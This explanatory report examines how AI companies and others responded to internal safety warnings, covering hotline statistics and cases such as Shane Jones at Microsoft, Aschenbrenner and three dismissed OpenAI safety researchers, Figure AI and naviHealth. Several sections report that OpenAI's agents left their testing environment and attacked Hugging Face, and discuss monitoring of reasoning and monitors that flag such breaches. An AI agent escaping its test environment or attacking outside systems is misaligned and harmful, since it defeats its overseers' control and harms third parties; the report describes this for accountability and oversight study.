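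A contracted red-teamer has less reason than an employee to expect a report to lead to corrective action. Organisations substantiated 33% of reports from third parties, including suppliers, contractors and customers, compared with about 44% of reports from employees. They took no action on 16% of substantiated third-party reports, compared with 11% of substantiated employee reports.

The safety engineer may still learn little from a high substantiation rate about what her company would do, because a report counts as substantiated even if it is only partly correct. There is no agreed safety limit, so the company could confirm that the model helped with 14 attacks, reject her view that this makes it too dangerous to release, and still record her report as substantiated.

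NAVEX's list of outcomes also fits her case badly, because it has no category for repairing a product or postponing its release. Either would probably be recorded as "other". Among confirmed reports on the environment, health and safety, 12% led to a change of policy and 22% to no action, both about twice the shares for workplace conduct. The 22% may include reports of hazards that someone had already removed and of hazards that the company decided to accept.

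If the engineer reported on 1 March and her case took the median time for a product safety case, it would close on 6 April, 15 days after the release. At the 2024 median of 20 days, it would have closed just before the release.

An AI company's own statistics would not quickly show whether internal reports lead to corrective action either. At NAVEX's median reporting rate and its overall share of reports about product safety, a company with 4,000 employees would receive about one product-safety report every two years. An AI developer might receive several times as many and still have too few to compare anonymous reports with named ones, so someone would have to read each case and find out what the company changed.

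Stubben and Welch's results are even harder to apply to catastrophic risks, because people usually sue after something has harmed them. A model that could help someone poison a city's water, but has not yet done so, leads to no lawsuits, whether or not its developer acted on an engineer's warning.

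## What happened to reports inside AI developers and deployers

A few cases are public enough to show what an AI developer did about a particular warning, from the first report to the result, which hotline statistics cannot show. In nearly all of these cases, the reporter failed to persuade the company and the dispute ended up in the news.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

In his spare time, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. On 1 December 2023 he reported what he believed was a way around its safeguards. He also found that harmless-looking prompts could produce disturbing pictures. For example, a prompt about abortion rights produced demons, and one about car accidents produced sexualised women beside the wrecks.

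Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. He says Microsoft's legal department told him to delete the post, which he did. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general. On 6 March he published letters to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board, and the broadcaster CNBC reported on them. Two days later, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts he had complained about.

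The blocks came 98 days after Jones's first report and two days after the press coverage, so publicity is the more likely cause. Microsoft had blocked certain words without removing the model's tendency to produce violent images, so CNBC could still get them from the car accident prompt. Microsoft and OpenAI said the method Jones reported in December had not bypassed their safety systems, which may explain why neither treated it as urgent. Jones still worked at Microsoft when he sent the March letters.

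### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control future AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its main technical secrets. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that colleagues found the memo helpful. He also said that after a serious security incident he sent it to some of the directors, and that the human resources department formally warned him for doing so.

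OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, citing a leak. He had sent a planning document about safety to three outside researchers for comment. He says he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at the time. He also says OpenAI told him that it dismissed him instead of giving him another warning because of his earlier memo about its security. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

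If his account is right, the memo contributed to his dismissal, even if the leak was also a real reason. But the law would help him only if the memo was a protected disclosure. In 2023 it probably was not, because weak security broke no obvious law and SB 53 did not yet exist. He had reached the directors, whom most designs for internal channels treat as the safest recipients, and he says that doing so got him into trouble.

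### Two warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

In 2026, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *The New York Times* saw the messages, according to its report carried by DT Next, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees say the company added no security measures.

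In this case, the recipients had the power to act, and the warning concerned the kind of failure that later happened. Because the emails still exist, the case depends less on memory than Aschenbrenner's does. The employees' statement that nothing changed is harder to check. OpenAI's spokesperson did not address the emails specifically. He said that the company takes security reports seriously and has internal channels for safety issues, but recognises "a need to move faster".

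At the end of October, OpenAI published a result relevant to how useful the warning might have been. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the company ran its new monitoring software on a replay of the events, and the software flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours in advance. A reviewer could have used that time to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI built the software after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and a replay does not show how many false alarms the software would have raised in an ordinary week. It is also not public whether the two employees had asked for anything similar.

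OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its 31 August reply to questions from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, according to a later letter from Casar and 19 colleagues. Congress therefore learned about them from a newspaper. SB 53 would not have fixed this, because it requires quarterly reports to directors only about concerns raised through the formal channel, and an email to an executive may not count.

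People outside OpenAI had trouble too. Independent researchers found flaws that let them see employees' internal messages, and others that could have exposed the company's code and users' chats. They say OpenAI at first disregarded them, while OpenAI says it acted immediately. Both accounts can't be right about the same reports, and neither side has published dates. If the researchers are right, contracted red-teamers can't count on a quick answer even when anyone could check the flaw they report.

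The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had left the testing environment. If the state proves this, the company will have failed to use warnings from other sources as well as those from employees.

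### The work of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Their case is the best documented dispute of this kind at an AI company, though OpenAI has not disclosed the evidence for its defence.

The three worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Much of their recent work was on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and investigators can read this "chain of thought" for signs of deception. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging developers to preserve it. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI and its main competitors.

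During the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs for models that would reason for longer while writing down less. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report published by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of how the researchers responded. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel that included the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

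Korbak was also the main technical contact for the evaluator METR when OpenAI let it examine the Hugging Face attack. He had argued internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to ensure that outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and the messaging app Signal.

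So they raised their concerns under their own names with colleagues, executives and at least one director. None of the published accounts mentions the Integrity Line or a formal report to Compliance. That fits OpenAI's policy, which encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first. But such discussions leave no case file showing who received a concern, when, and what they decided.

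### The investigation and the dismissals

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks the company told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at two o'clock and dismissed them.

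They say they were given different explanations. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Korbak says he learned only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reproduces Korbak's post, which says nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and adds, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job."

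Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access for her work, and she says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported this at once and told nobody else what the message contained. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself. Courts in employment cases often treat a changed explanation as a sign that the first one was a pretext. But OpenAI may mean that it objected to something she did with the access, which it has not specified.

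The phone checks can affect even employees who never speak to outsiders. Using a personal phone keeps a hotline visit off the company's network, but an employee who unlocks that phone for the security team during an investigation into something else could lose her anonymity if it holds a saved report key or shows the hotline's website in its browser history. Automatic deletion reduces that risk, and Korbak calls it a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but he and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited it as a reason for dismissing them. OpenAI says that Signal was not approved, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

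### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They asked the company to honour its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, keep its models monitorable, let its researchers talk openly with the wider safety field, and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their fear that the company's messages about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They deny being The Information's source and say that board members and top executives knew about their contacts with outsiders.

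OpenAI replied the next day in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It also said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of honest mistakes. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

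OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Agreeing was easy because Sam Altman had already promised on 12 September to expand outside evaluators' access. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that OpenAI would have said it supported the proposals whether or not it meant to follow them. He suggests that a better early test is whether the company writes the clear rules the letter asks for.

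### What remains unproven

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while the *Journal* describes a suspicion about the models' internal designs. Either could be a valuable trade secret. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and nobody has publicly shown that he received any from the three.

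It is also unproven that their safety work led to the dismissals. The timing is suggestive, since all three had spoken out on safety and two had helped investigate the company's most embarrassing incident. But others at OpenAI criticised it openly without losing their jobs, and Korbak had posted that he was glad to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what it did. The researchers' account would be much stronger if anyone else the security team questioned had used Signal in the same way, kept quiet about safety and kept their job. If similar breaches had previously led OpenAI to dismiss people with no record of dissent, that would greatly strengthen its account.

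Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, thinks the sharing had no legal protection. He knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and he thinks there probably shouldn't be one. He adds that this does not settle whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the employees.

Balesni says he took his proposal internally to a director and an executive in August. If that counted as a report of a violation under section 1102.5, the dismissal would fall within the 90 days in which California presumes retaliation. But he was arguing about which models the industry should build, and an opaque design would probably be a violation only if it broke the company's published framework. He might have a stronger claim under SB 53's section on catastrophic danger, which lists escape from a developer's control, but a proposal about future designs may not be specific enough. Korbak's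 complaint about METR's access has a similar problem, because he could cite no law that gave METR a right to access.

OpenAI could therefore have acted lawfully even if it had a poor reason for dismissing three people who warned it about safety. Only the evidence from its investigation can show whether the reason was good or poor, and the three say they have not seen that evidence in writing.

### After the dismissals

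Korbak said in October that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. This account is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, but staff would be expected to feel this fear whether or not OpenAI had a good reason for its actions. They cannot see the evidence either, so they do not know which rule three respected colleagues broke and have to avoid coming close to breaking any.

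Later that month OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. The pilot is evidence against the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to exclude outsiders, though the redactions show the company still controls what outsiders may tell the public. METR has since hired Greenblatt.

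Anthropic gave METR staff access close to that of its own employees and told employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures, so employees know in advance which subjects are off limits. A similar rule at OpenAI might have prevented the dispute there, or at least made it easy to see who had broken the rule.

In a letter on 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", and the public evidence supports little more than that.

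### Two more disputed dismissals

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The accusation is unrelated to her objections, so whether the dismissal was retaliation depends on whether the accusation is true and whether OpenAI would normally dismiss someone for it, neither of which is publicly known.

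Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, sued the company in November 2025. In the lawsuit, he alleges that he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that the company weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors. Figure dismissed him in September 2025, days after what he calls his clearest written complaints. Figure says he performed poorly and that his allegations are false.

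Gruendel's claim fits existing law better than most warnings about AI do, because workplace safety law already covers hazards to workers, such as a robot that can break the skull of someone working beside it. He can also point to a second possible violation, the alleged change to a plan that investors had relied on. An engineer who warns that a language model may help a stranger attack a water plant has neither advantage. Figure may also have to hand over Gruendel's performance reviews and the messages about his complaints, so the lawsuit could produce internal evidence that the OpenAI dispute lacks.

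### Warnings from deployers and product staff

Lukasz Krupski, a service technician at Tesla in Norway, says the company ignored the safety concerns he raised internally. Tesla dismissed him in 2022. He gave a large collection of internal files to the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, which reported in May 2023 that they contained thousands of customer complaints about sudden acceleration and unexpected braking involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. A Tesla lawyer said a disgruntled former employee had abused his access. The files also contained employees' personal data, so Tesla had a legitimate complaint as well as an interest in keeping the rest secret.

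In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add safeguards to the system. The American road safety regulator had opened the investigation behind that recall in August 2021, before Krupski leaked his files. The leak therefore did not start the process, though it may have added to the pressure on Tesla.

In 2023 the health news site STAT reported on a case similar to the invented one of the nurse who handles appeals. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm to predict how long elderly patients would need rehabilitation. According to former employees and internal documents, managers wanted patients' stays to be within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who departed from it risked their jobs. UnitedHealth said the tool only guided staff and did not decide coverage. The employees' knowledge was valuable because no single patient could have seen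 the target. Patients' families later sued and had to rely on insurance rules, since no AI-specific law applied.

Public agencies can ignore such warnings for years. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated supposed welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. This crude method involved no machine learning, but it caused the kind of mass error that an AI system could also cause. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the debts, explained to the head of her department in 2017 why they were wrong. The government stopped relying on the method only in late 2019, when a court challenge was under way. Her report is known because a royal commission later examined the scheme in public and could compel officials to produce their emails.

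### What staff know and whether they trust the channels

These are accounts of individual cases, and a survey could show how common such experiences are. AIWI's interviews with insiders are the closest to such a survey, but they cannot be used to estimate the percentage of insiders who have had similar experiences.

A July 2026 petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI gives a rough idea of how many staff will put their names to a concern. Wang put the number of signatories at 1,386, which she guessed was 8% to 10% of all employees at the leading companies. That implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. But signing with more than a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting one's own manager, so the share who would report a manager is probably far smaller. The petition also doesn't show what the other 90% or so think, since they may disagree, may not have seen it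 or may be afraid to sign.

An anonymous survey of all OpenAI staff could show how the October dismissals affected their willingness to report a danger, but only if the company had asked the same questions before the dismissals.

### Changes after reports and changes after publicity

No company in these cases is documented to have made a correction because of an internal report alone. Microsoft blocked prompts after Jones went to the press. The disputes over OpenAI's exit agreements and Google DeepMind's non-disparagement clause also progressed only when outsiders could read the terms. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea of "pacing" AI development in September 2026, about two months after the staff petition. Their endorsements came within days of the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

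Publicity sometimes led only to a statement. In 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, and employees told *The Washington Post* that the company had rushed safety tests. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that five senators responded by sending the company a letter with questions. The letter asked for written answers but could not oblige OpenAI to repeat the tests.

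Accidents moved companies further than internal warnings or public resignations did. OpenAI built the new monitors only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, although two employees had already said by email that the monitoring was inadequate. Their emails may still have helped someone who later argued for the monitors, but nobody outside the company can tell. Coxon's resignation also stemmed partly from the attack, since he called METR's report on it a turning point for him. The attack led to an outside investigation, then to his public resignation, and only then to the executives' statements.

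### The cases that nobody sees

Journalists mostly hear about warnings that the company rejected and that became newsworthy after an accident or a dismissal. There is no dispute to cover when a manager reads an engineer's warning and promptly fixes the model. A deleted warning usually gets no coverage either if nothing goes wrong.

Ten or so public cases cannot give a success rate for AI companies. Suppose two companies each receive 100 serious warnings. The first fixes 80 of the problems and suppresses 15 warnings, and the press reports its failure to act on the other five. The second fixes 20 and suppresses 75, and the press also reports five failures. Outsiders see five failures and no successes at each company, although the first fixed four times as many problems. The absence of documented corrections is therefore weak evidence that corrections are rare.

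The two emails about monitoring look prescient because the attack followed. OpenAI's executives may have received dozens of other warnings that year about dangers that never appeared, and they could not know in advance which was right. This would excuse them more if they had disputed the warning, but they answered that the schedule mattered more.

Anonymous reports are the hardest to observe. Jones, Aschenbrenner, Gruendel and the three OpenAI researchers all raised their concerns under their own names, and the employees who warned about monitoring were anonymous only when they spoke to the press. The SEC complaint is the one clear case of an anonymous report to an authority, and its outcome is unknown. The cases therefore don't show whether anonymity helps at an AI company. Some people who reported openly, with expertise and access to top executives, changed nothing and then lost their jobs.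 One written warning reached the right executives months before an accident but led to no added safeguards, according to the people who sent it.

The table leaves out how long each company took to answer, because that is seldom public.

| Case | Channel | Answer | What changed | What happened to the reporter | Organisation's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Microsoft | Internal, then public; named | Referred him to OpenAI | Some prompts blocked two days after his public letters | Still employed in March 2024 | The reported method did not bypass safeguards |
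| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Memo to colleagues and directors; named | A formal warning, he says | Nothing publicly linked to the memo | Dismissed | Dismissed for a leak, not for his concerns |
| Two employees, OpenAI | Emails to executives; named internally, anonymous in the press | Tests had to stay on schedule | Nothing before the attack, they say | Not public | Takes all security concerns seriously |
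| Safety executive, OpenAI | Internal objections; named | Not public | Nothing publicly linked to her objections | Dismissed | Dismissed for discrimination, which she denies |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI | Colleagues, executives and a director; named | Agreement with their later recommendations | Pilot with outside evaluators, which OpenAI had already promised | Dismissed | Dismissed for mishandling sensitive information |
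| Gruendel, Figure AI | Chief executive and chief engineer; named | Disputed | A weaker safety plan, he says | Dismissed; sued | Dismissed for poor performance |
| Krupski, Tesla | Internal, then a newspaper | Ignored, he says | Recall from an investigation that began before the leak | Dismissed | A disgruntled employee abused his access |
| Former naviHealth staff | Press | Denial | Lawsuits by patients' families | Some risked their jobs, they say | The tool did not decide coverage |
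| Taylor, Australian government | Head of department; named | No correction | Method abandoned in late 2019, during a court challenge | Vindicated by a public inquiry | The government conceded that the debts were unlawful |
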